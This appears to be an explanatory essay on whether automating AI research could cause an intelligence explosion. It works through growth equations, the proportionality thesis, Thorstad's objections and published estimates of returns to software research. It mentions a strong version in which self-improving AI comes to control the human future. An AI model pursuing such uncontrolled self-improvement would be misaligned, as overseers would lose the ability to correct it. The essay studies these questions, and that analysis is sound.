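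Kurzweil's basic model lies exactly on that boundary. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is an exponential. Knowledge and computing power increase each other, but the growth rate stays constant. Feedback therefore produces an explosion only if the growth exponent exceeds 1, which depends on the returns to intelligence.

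To get acceleration, Kurzweil assumed that the resources N devoted to computing grow exponentially and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to NV. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to N. If N doubled every ten years, for example, a growth rate of 10% a year would become 20% after a decade and 40% after two. This is double-exponential growth, which has no singularity.

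Sandberg asked why N should follow its own steady exponential when the economy that supplies the resources also benefits from knowledge. If resources respond even slightly to knowledge, the singularity returns. If they grow as W^0.1, knowledge grows as W^1.1, the exponent of the worked example. Kurzweil's model avoids the singularity because spending rises with time regardless of what the computers achieve.

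Kurzweil defended his choice in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge. He found it hard to justify theoretically raising knowledge to a power greater than 1, but he could justify a logarithm. He argued that when the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises only a little, roughly as the logarithm of the number of users, n. The total value to all users is then proportional to n log n. He suggested that knowledge might grow in the same way, which again leads to a double exponential.

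He also cited the historical data and the unlikelihood of infinite knowledge. The data no longer support him, as chips have fallen far behind his double exponential. The argument from infinity is no stronger. Sandberg reports that two economists, Hakenes and Irmen, used a similar argument to rule out every growth exponent except 1. An exponent above 1 makes knowledge infinite at some future date, and one below 1 makes it zero at some past date. For example, the 0.9 curve in the table reaches zero at t = −10. Sandberg replied that an abstract model need not hold for all time.

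### Between exponential and singular growth

Kurzweil's logarithm leads to an equation just beyond the exponential:

dA/dt = A log A.

When the logarithm of A grows at a speed equal to its own value, it grows exponentially, so A grows as a double exponential, which is super-exponential but never becomes infinite. In the feedback equation with a simple power, however, all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity. Ord therefore warns against treating a rising growth rate as proof of a coming singularity. For example, if growth were 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, A would rise roughly as e^(0.05t²), which never becomes infinite.

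A curve with a singularity can also grow more slowly than one without, over the range that matters. Moravec solved a version of the equation that can start from 1, dA/dt = A(1 + log A), and the solution is a double exponential with no singularity. The hyperbola for p = 1.1 has a singularity and starts at the same level and growth rate, but at t = 5 it has reached 1,024 and the double exponential about 10⁶⁴. The double exponential has the higher growth rate at a given level until A passes about 5 × 10¹⁵, so an AI that improved by fifteen orders of magnitude would do so sooner on that curve.

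A general test separates the two kinds of growth. Write the equation as dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. At level A, the system takes a time of dA/f(A) to climb the next small step dA. Adding up the steps from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If the sum converges, its value is the date on which A becomes infinite; otherwise, A never does. For A^p, the integral of A^(−p) converges only when p is above 1, which agrees with the earlier solution. For A log A, the integral is log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but has no limit. For A(log A)², the integral converges.

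| f(A) | Growth of A, ignoring constants | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| constant | t | no |
| √A | t² | no |
| A | e^t | no |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | no |
| A (log A)² | e^(1/(t*−t)) | yes |
| A² | 1/(t*−t) | yes |
| e^A | −log(t*−t) | yes |

Further cases fall between the fourth and fifth rows. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, and multiplying by further nested logarithms gives still faster growth without a singularity. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces a singularity. Moravec found this pattern and wondered what lay at its limit.

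The chance that a real process falls in this narrow zone depends on one's assumptions. If growth follows a power of A and the exponent could be anything, the chance that the exponent is exactly 1 is negligible. Ord argues that A log A could arise naturally when the two factors have different sources, for instance if A counts AI researchers and each one benefits a little from the work of all the others. But he concedes that growth would leave the zone if ideas got even slightly harder to find. The zone is much wider if improvement comes in discrete rounds, which cannot produce a singularity unless the rounds get ever shorter.

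The test depends on f at every level up to infinity, so data from a limited range cannot settle the result, since growth may speed up or slow down at higher levels. Ord would still count a measured growth exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. Some changes of scale do not affect the result. A researcher who plots the logarithm of A may see a straight line where one who plots A sees an exponential, but both will find a singularity on the same date or not at all, because a number becomes infinite exactly when its logarithm does.

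### What Sandberg's survey left unmodelled

Sandberg sorted such models by the nine meanings of "technological singularity" he found in the literature. He put Solomonoff's and Moravec's models under accelerating change, self-improving technology and infinite progress. He left Kurzweil's model out of the infinite progress category because nothing in it becomes infinite. His survey also covers growth that levels off, like that of a population running out of food.

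Sandberg judged its most solid finding to be that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. Those returns can come from several inputs combined, even if each has diminishing returns by itself. In one economic model he describes, research uses both capital and earlier discoveries, and their exponents add together. If the sum exceeds 1, the economy can have a singularity even with a fixed population.

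Another of his examples shows why f has to stay positive. In a model of cities by Bettencourt and colleagues, wealth rises faster than population, while maintenance costs a constant amount per person. A large enough city grows towards a singularity until it runs short of resources. A city that starts too small cannot cover its maintenance costs, so it shrinks.

Sandberg reserved the term "intelligence explosion" for smarter systems improving themselves, and did not apply it to any of the three AI-related models. Solomonoff modelled the size of a workforce, and Moravec and Kurzweil modelled knowledge and computing power. Sandberg noted a lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur and called this perhaps the hardest problem in the field. He thought that modelling intelligence would require understanding superhuman minds in general, or at least finding limits on what they could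 do.

The variable in Bostrom's later equation is intelligence, but he gives it no unit. In recent economic models, A usually stands for the efficiency with which AI systems use computing power, so doubling A on the same hardware doubles the amount of AI labour. Ord points out that this describes a labour explosion, in which the number of workers grows but their ability stays the same. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because at every stage the AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent.

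## The returns to intelligence that an explosion requires

A growth exponent above 1 means AI improves at a higher proportional rate as it becomes more capable. That happens only if better systems gain design ability faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find. Good assumed this, and later writers tried to state the assumption precisely.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

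The philosopher David Chalmers broke Good's argument into premises in *The Singularity* (2010). He supposed that people build an AI more intelligent than themselves, that this AI builds a successor that exceeds it by at least the same margin, and so on. If every system in the chain can do this, the chain eventually reaches a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

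The chain depends on the claim, which Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it holds, an AI 10% more intelligent than its maker can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and at that rate intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. The thesis fails if returns diminish. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence never rises by more than about 21% in total.

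The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. It does not specify how long each generation takes, and gains of 10% at regular intervals would be ordinary exponential growth. Chalmers therefore added a separate premise that the machines would run on much faster hardware than the human brain, and so would take each step sooner than people could.

Whether gains in intelligence are proportionate also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a measure of intelligence goes from 100 to 110 to 121, a gain of 10% each time. Its base-10 logarithm goes from 2 to about 2.041 to 2.083, so the percentage gains shrink even though the machines are the same. Chalmers conceded that the argument would almost certainly fail on some such rescaled measure, and he restricted it to measures that agree with intuition. He also gave a version that does not rely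 on the concept of intelligence. It requires only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, if better programmers can create programs that are proportionately better at programming. Other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, would then explode only if they improved along with the self-amplifying ability.

His evidence for the thesis was thin. He thought a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that made the next generation's gain much larger than 10%. He also observed that Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person would design nothing of importance, even though he considered the difference between them relatively small.

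Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and regretted that none of the commentators had focused on it. One of them, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, had objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum gain in every generation. This answers the logical objection but doesn't show whether real systems would achieve that minimum.

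Chalmers also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, and Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns. Because the two arguments have the same form, defenders of the intelligence explosion need facts about AI design to show that it is different.

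### Returns on reinvested thinking, and the fossil record

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated an intelligence explosion as a question about investment. An AI invests cognitive work in making minds larger, faster or better designed, and those minds then do more cognitive work. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on the return on each round.

He returned to his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, using the first self-sustaining man-made one, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 neutrons in the next round, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products, and this delay kept the reaction slow enough to manage. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same 1.0006 return, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

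Low returns would produce what Yudkowsky called an intelligence fizzle. Suppose an AI that invests w units of work in improving itself gains only log(w) units. Investing a thousand units then gains about 6.9, and adding those to the investment raises the gain by less than 0.01. On this view, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish little more than one. With returns around 1, AI labour would gradually speed up the exponential growth of the world economy. Returns far above 1 would produce an explosion.

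Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue that the returns to intelligence are high. Getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took about 1.8 million. If minds became drastically harder to improve as they became more intelligent, the second step should have taken much longer than the first. The choice of species may be arbitrary, but brain size also rose linearly or slightly faster over the whole period. When he announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky wrote that this curve suggests additional brain tissue was becoming more worthwhile, presumably because its wiring had improved. He cautioned that it does not directly measure how much intelligence a larger brain adds.

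Selection for intelligence might also have grown stronger in the later period, as hominids came to compete more by cleverness. A thousandfold increase in that pressure could hide steeply diminishing returns. Yudkowsky replied with population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the species, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. An advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000 therefore gives a 6% chance and a wait of 875 generations. If the typical advantage had shrunk to 0.3%, the chance would have been 0.6% and the wait 8,750 generations, so the brain would have evolved much more slowly. He allowed one exception, which is that sexual selection can reward a small edge in cleverness far beyond its practical value.

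This is decent evidence that minds do not suddenly become harder to improve near the human level, at least for natural selection. But natural selection was no better a designer when it worked on *Homo erectus* than on *Australopithecus*. The fossil record therefore contains no feedback loop of the kind Good described, and we can't learn from it how much a smarter designer adds. Yudkowsky thought the next step was for each side to write down its curve of returns, so that past observations could rule out some of the curves.

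### From Jones's idea equation to a threshold

Economists already had such a curve for human research. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives it in this form:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant reflecting their productivity. The power λ allows for duplicated effort and is at most 1. If it is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.41 times as fast. The power β represents diminishing returns to ideas, meaning that each improvement tends to need more research effort than the last. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, every doubling of A divides that rate by 2^β, so growth slows whenever β is above zero. In Jones's account, technology has nevertheless grown exponentially because the population and the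 number of researchers did too.

AI changes where the researchers come from. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, and C the computing power devoted to AI research. The amount of AI labour is then

L = CA.

Substituting CA for L in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

In a software intelligence explosion the stock of hardware stays fixed, so δC^λ is a constant. This is the feedback equation again, with a growth exponent of

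p = 1 + λ − β.

The exponent is above 1 when λ is greater than β, that is, when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the returns to research, or how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. To see why, suppose that the number of researchers, L, grows exponentially, so cumulative input soon doubles at the same pace. Efficiency, A, can grow at a steady rate only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which requires λ/β doublings of A for each doubling of L. Doubling efficiency also doubles the AI workforce, so growth accelerates only if each doubling of research input more than doubles efficiency.

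Some papers, including *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, use r for the growth exponent instead. The difference is easy to miss because the threshold is 1 on both definitions, but other values mean different things. With λ = 1, returns to research of 0.5 give linear growth, whereas an exponent of 0.5 gives quadratic growth.

| λ | β | Returns to research, r | Growth exponent, p | Growth of A |
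|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | singular |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 | singular |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 1.17 | singular |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | exponential |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.75 | slower than exponential |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | linear |

### Six months for the first doubling

Suppose λ is 1 and the efficiency of AI software takes six months to double for the first time. If r is 1.2, β is 0.83, and each doubling requires 2^0.83, or 1.78, times as much work as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long as the last. The intervals run 6 months, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 and so on, and add up to a finite total of about 55 months, at which point the equation reaches its singularity.

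If r is 0.8, β is 1.25 and each doubling requires 2.38 times as much work as the last. The workforce only doubles each time, so each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before, and progress keeps slowing without ever stopping.

| Returns to research, r | Second doubling | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 38 months | 50 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
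| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 years | 82 years |

The cases differ by less than two months in their second doubling, but by almost eight decades in the time to a millionfold gain. An AI company watching its own progress would have trouble telling them apart in the first year.

The ratio r determines whether growth speeds up, but not how quickly it does so. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.2, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, and the singularity moves from 55 months to about 107. Extra researchers speed up the work less in this case, and the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly. The ratio of λ to β is the same, but the pace of acceleration depends on the difference λ − β, which is half as large.

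All this assumes that AI does all the research and that only software improves. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, generalises Jones's model to a network of research sectors, in which progress in one sector raises productivity in others. It also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Both loops can help offset diminishing returns to ideas. Growth might therefore be explosive even if software's own returns were below 1, provided that better software also improved chips and raised output enough to fund more of them.

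### Thorstad's pond

The philosopher David Thorstad believes that defenders of the singularity have not justified growth assumptions of this kind. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. Good ideas get harder to find, just as the fish that bite readily in the shallows are caught first and the rest are deeper and shrewder. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15%.

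Thorstad thinks that research problems themselves become harder, so research productivity would decline even if machines did the work. He grants that AI systems are good at handling large stocks of knowledge, and that the labour of mastering such a stock is one reason human research becomes less productive. Even a small decline in productivity, compounded over many rounds of self-improvement, would in his view put strong downward pressure on growth.

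The equation already includes that decline, as β. Thorstad acknowledges that even many arguments for the singularity include diminishing returns. The disagreement is over whether AI labour, which also compounds, grows faster than the difficulty. In the case with r at 1.2, after twenty doublings the next one requires about 104,000 times as much work as the first. By then there are more than a million times as many AI researchers, so it takes a tenth as long as the first. With the original workforce, it would take 52,000 years.

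Research on drugs and crops is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that β is above zero in those fields, which hardly anyone denies, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. A new medicine does not add to the research workforce. In pharmacology and agriculture, the growth of that workforce depended on budgets and universities, so nothing ensured that it kept up with the difficulty of the problems.

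Thorstad's argument against Chalmers is stronger. The comparison between Turing and an average person is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. High returns at that point are no evidence that returns stay high afterward.

The example has other flaws. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and yet much worse at designing computers, so design ability and intelligence are different. The proportionality thesis also requires the machine to inherit its designer's ability, whatever that is, but Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything. Finally, Turing's achievements suggest that his advantage as a designer was enormous. If so, a large difference in ability produced a large difference in results, rather than a small one being amplified.

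The objection about local evidence also applies to r. Any estimate from past data describes research people have already done, and β could rise as AI moves beyond it. Suppose that r is 1.2 for the first ten doublings and 0.8 afterward. Efficiency rises a thousandfold in 38 months, and the next doubling takes less than two months. Each later doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, but the first seven after r falls still take less than the original six months apiece. The total gain is about 130,000-fold in just over five years. No singularity occurs, but a society living through those years might not notice the difference.

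### Weak and strong versions

Thorstad argues against a demanding hypothesis, on which growth in AI's intelligence keeps accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and controls the human future. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson start from a looser hypothesis, which requires only a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. They defend both a weak and a strong version of it. They argue that the weak version is much better supported and much less vulnerable to the objections, yet nearly as worrying for anyone concerned with AI safety. They support the strong version with evidence from machine learning that strong growth assumptions are plausible, and with a new mathematical model of the conditions for such growth.

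*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, another response to the philosophical critics, concedes more to them. It judges the most extreme takeoff scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change the capabilities of AI models enough to matter for safety.

Retreating to a weaker version of the hypothesis is reasonable, since a short burst of progress could be dangerous even without a singularity. But a weaker hypothesis is less distinctive. A weak enough version would hold whenever AI made research somewhat faster for a while, and predicting that doesn't require a feedback model. The returns to research still affect how large the burst is and when it ends.

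### Counting Avas

Thorstad also questions how much gains in AI efficiency increase intelligence. Citing a survey by Thompson and colleagues, he reports that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, the growth in transistor counts would have made computers about 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

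Some of this again depends on the scale. Chess and Go players are ranked by Elo rating, which is logarithmic. Every additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to an opponent's by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in that ratio. Thorstad would answer that defenders of the singularity still need to provide a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially.

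The economists' model counts AI researchers and holds their intelligence fixed, and it assumes that copies of the same researcher contribute as much as different people would. *Rebooting the Singularity* sets gamma to 1 by default, so that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power, C times A. A commenter challenged this on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one of the paper's authors had presented it. The commenter argued that two human researchers bring different training, backgrounds and ideas to a project, whereas two copies of an AI are identical. The commenter added that OpenAI's own results show accuracy rising only linearly as computing power rises exponentially.

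The author replied that extra copies would work on many tasks in parallel, so their contribution has little to do with accuracy on a single task. If a machine duplicated a talented machine-learning researcher, the copies would arrive with no new ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones, as people do all the time. A laboratory that hired the same number of engineers instead would draw on a limited pool of talent, and the later recruits would be less able on average. The author concluded that gamma is approximately 1.

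The commenter accepted that a few Avas would add roughly proportional output, but expected diminishing returns after that. A company staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory", with her blind spots built into everything it did. In the commenter's view, science advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement between different people.

If L is (CA)^γ instead of CA, the same derivation gives returns to research of γλ/β, so redundancy among copies lowers r directly. In the case where r is 1.2, γ has to stay above 0.83 for an explosion, which means that each doubling of the number of copies must add at least 78% to the useful labour. With slightly more overlap between copies, progress would slow down instead. If r is 2, an increase of 41% per doubling would be enough. The dispute about Ava could therefore decide the outcome if returns are only slightly above the threshold,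 but it matters much less if they are well above it.

Human teams are an uncertain guide to how copies of an AI would perform. Yudkowsky thinks human science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, and that an extra decade achieves much more than extra people. One possible reason is that discoveries build on earlier ones and have to come in sequence, which would limit AI researchers just as much. But he puts more weight on human limitations, such as bureaucracy, the years of schooling every newcomer needs, and the slowness of sharing thoughts through speech. Copies of an AI would avoid at least some of these.

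His example is a 1999 internet chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, and a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but lost after 62 moves. In an update, Yudkowsky noted that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum, which substantially weakens the evidence. A team of AIs could have copied its strongest player's skill to every member. That would have improved the votes but removed the variety of opinion that the commenter thinks research depends on.

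## Estimates of the returns from past software progress

Researchers can estimate r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, before research is automated. They can compare how fast software has improved over past decades with how fast research effort grew. Most published estimates lie between about 0.8 and 4, on both sides of the threshold of 1. The estimates depend heavily on what the estimator counts as research and as progress.

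### Dividing one growth rate by another

If research input and software efficiency both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r this way for computer algorithms of all kinds in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). On large problems, the typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year. American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which stand in for research input, grew by about 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. They say to take this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt".

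The shortcut of dividing growth rates can give a badly wrong estimate of r, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) showed in *Estimating Idea Production*, using the open-source chess program Stockfish. They converted its gains in Elo rating between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent savings in computing time, counting about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency, and found that efficiency grew by 55% a year. They measured research input by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes, which grew by 23% a year. Dividing the two rates gives an r of 2.4, well above the threshold for explosive growth. But when they fitted Jones's full equation to 255 measurements of the program's strength, they got an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

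One weakness of the shortcut is that it uses yearly input, whereas r depends on cumulative input. A team of constant size that has worked for one year doubles its cumulative work in the second year, although its yearly input hasn't grown. If its software improved, dividing the growth rates would give an infinite r. The two measures of input grow at the same pace only after a long period of exponential growth.

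An r of 0.83 is only slightly below the threshold. With the fitted values of λ and β, fully automated development would make each doubling of efficiency take only about 6% longer than the one before. The 95% range, from 0.53 to 1.12, includes explosive values. Because the input is tests rather than people, the estimate partly measures the returns to computing power. A thousand AI programmers with a fixed number of computers could propose many more changes to Stockfish than they could test.

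Erdil and colleagues also applied their method to the whole American economy and got an r of about 0.25. The number of researchers and productivity had risen so closely together that 67 years of data were only about as informative as three for estimating λ and β separately. The ratio of λ to β is easier to estimate, but it doesn't determine how quickly growth accelerates.

### From chess to language models

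Few fields have records as detailed as Stockfish's. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, with the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halving every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They measured research input by counting how many people published papers on the subject. This simpler method gave an r of 1.45, which implies that the number of people publishing doubled about every 13 months.

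They then used Bayesian inference, starting with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5. The single growth rate narrowed the range to between 0.8 and 2.4, with a median of 1.44. This is a lot of narrowing for one observation, and it is valid only if Jones's equation describes vision research, which one observation can't test. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this work, puts more weight on chess because the chess data are the best.

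Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill extended the method to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Epoch AI published in November 2025. Their central estimates, reproduced in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), are 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

Eth and Davidson considered several fields and judged that r for AI software was probably between 1 and 4. They went above the raw vision figure because it leaves out some capability gains and post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run. But researchers made the historical gains while their hardware was growing, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth, so Eth and Davidson cut their range to about 0.5 to 2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares their original range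 of 1 to 4 with a later estimate of 1.2, from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025). The later estimate already accounts for constant hardware, so the comparison makes the two look further apart than they are.

| Estimate | Field and data | Method | r | Range | Adjusted for fixed compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess; strength and daily tests | Fit of the full equation | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) | No |
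| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision; one growth rate and author counts | Bayesian | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90%) | No |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning; same kind of data | Bayesian | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 (90%) | No |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic puzzles; same kind of data | Bayesian | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90%) | No |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming; same kind of data | Bayesian | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90%) | No |
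| Eth and Davidson | AI software; earlier estimates from several fields | Judgement | none given | 1 to 4 | No; 0.5 to 2 when adjusted |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software; starts from the vision estimate | Successive adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Yes |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models; one growth rate and publication records | Bayesian | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) | No |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision; same kind of data | Bayesian | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) | No |

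### How Davidson and Houlden reached 1.2

Davidson and Houlden started from the vision estimate, rounded to 1.4, and changed it five times.

| Reason for the change | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI, so each doubling counts as two | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
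| Returns decline as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

The fourth change has the most direct evidence. OpenAI had measured progress in image recognition at a fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months instead of nine, so Davidson and Houlden multiplied r by 9/16. The other changes rely more on judgement. For the first, small machine-learning experiments suggested that each doubling should count as 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. If they had used 1.7 and kept the other steps the same, the final r would be almost exactly 1. Without the first change, it would be about 0.6.

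The result is close to the original 1.4 only because large upward and downward corrections nearly cancel. Davidson and Houlden got the range of 0.4 to 3.6 by dividing and multiplying their central estimate by three, so it isn't a statistical interval.

### Compressing years of progress into one

They put this range into a simulation that starts when AI takes over all AI research. By their definition, that happens when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power then stays constant. The simulation randomly draws one of thousands of possible combinations of four numbers and follows the software through successive doublings.

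| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Orders of magnitude before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in the pace of progress from doubling the number of researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour. In one of Davidson and Houlden's calculations, 30 times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, because parallel work overlaps and experiments still need computers. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies this by another 5.5, for a total of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers gave estimates between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be conservative, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easy improvements.

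They assume that software had recently been doubling every three months, so the first doubling takes about eleven days at the median. The next takes about 3% less time. But r falls with every doubling, reaching zero when software reaches its limits. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to those limits, and progress begins to slow.

| Progress at the recent overall pace | Within a year | Within four months |
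|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Better software and more computing power are each assumed to account for half of the recent pace of overall progress, so three years of overall progress is equivalent to six years of progress from software alone.

Feedback contributes little to the one-year results. If software progress jumped to six times its old pace and stayed there, three years of progress would fit into one without any further acceleration. About 60% of the initial speed-ups in the range are at least that large, and about 17% reach the factor of 20 needed for ten years of progress in one. These shares are very close to the simulated probabilities. The four-month results do depend on feedback, because ten years of progress in four months requires a 60-fold speed-up, which is larger than any initial speed-up in the range.

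Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They consider the distance to the limits of software especially uncertain. The model assumes smooth trends, so it excludes a radically better approach to AI and a sudden end to progress with the current one. The forecast is probably too low in one respect, because the model holds computing power constant. Starting at full automation probably pushes it too high, since earlier systems would have used up some of the easy improvements. However, a version with gradual automation gave much the same results.

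### What counts as research

Counting authors gives equal weight to a leading researcher and a student on a first paper. It also requires deciding which researchers belong to the field. Language models use residual connections (shortcuts between the layers of a network), which drew heavily on work in computer vision, yet a count of language researchers leaves out the people who did that work. Defining the field more broadly usually lowers the measured growth of research, and so raises the estimate of r, because an established field grows more slowly than a new specialty within it.

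Ho and Whitfill also estimated research input at a single company. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With computing power weighted at two-thirds, roughly its share of the research budget, total input grew about 3.2-fold a year. The training efficiency of language models grew about threefold a year. Because growth was this fast, the shortcut has to use the logarithms of these growth factors, and it gives an r of about 0.96, half the figure from publication records. This measure leaves out research at universities and other companies, which OpenAI also uses.

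Counting only people creates a different error, because their computers improved too. Suppose a field's workforce doubles, its hardware grows, and its software becomes four times as efficient. Counting only staff gives an r of 2. If the extra hardware alone would have doubled efficiency, the new staff account for only one doubling, and r is 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that this error biases existing estimates upward. Newer data won't easily fix the problem, because spending on computing power has kept growing. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that it was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

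Ho and Whitfill give a simple correction for constant hardware. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input and can't grow, only the remaining third responds to AI labour, and r falls by two-thirds. This lowers their estimate of r for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. The size of the correction depends on how well extra labour can replace computing power.

### What counts as progress

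The efficiency figures are just as uncertain. Researchers usually define software progress as the fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) collects estimates whose error ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess was tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. If research input grows 3.2-fold a year, as in the calculation for OpenAI, tenfold progress implies an r of about 2. The ends of his range imply an r of 0.6 and 3.4, an interval that includes nearly every value in dispute.

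Ho also doubts that new algorithms explain most of the measured progress. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so tenfold progress a year would make it about a million times as efficient, yet the two language models have fairly similar designs. He thinks much of the difference in efficiency comes from better training data, including text written by other models. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computing power, but the 3% doesn't count what was used to train the larger model.

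If data companies and their workers produced much of the improvement, a count of algorithm researchers understates the effort behind it, and the estimate of r is too high. An explosion is still possible, since AI systems could also filter data, write more of it and build practice tasks for their successors.

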